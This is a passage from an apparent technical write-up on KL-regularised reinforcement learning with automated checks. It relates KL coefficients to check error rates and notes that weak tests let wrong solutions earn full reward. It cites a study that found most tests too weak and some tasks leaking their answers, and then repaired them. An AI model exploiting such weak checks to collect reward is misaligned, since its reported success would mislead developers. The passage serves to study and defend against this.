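| 1% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 485 million | 0.05 |

Thinking Machines' suggested coefficient of 0.05, applied to the KL divergence of the whole response, would imply that the check is extremely reliable. A coefficient of zero corresponds to a check that never makes mistakes. Developers can also defend lower values because they usually want the answer most likely to be correct rather than the full spread of answers, but that is a choice about what the model should do and doesn't follow from the check's accuracy.

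Many checks also make errors that no coefficient can correct. If a test accepts some wrong solutions but never rejects a right one, failing answers should get no probability, so β should approach zero. But the wrong answers that pass still earn the same reward as the right ones, so changing β can't separate them. When Ivison and colleagues used a language model to examine their tasks, it flagged 76.4% of the tests as too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% of the tasks as giving the answer away at the start. They then used the model to repair the faulty tasks before training.
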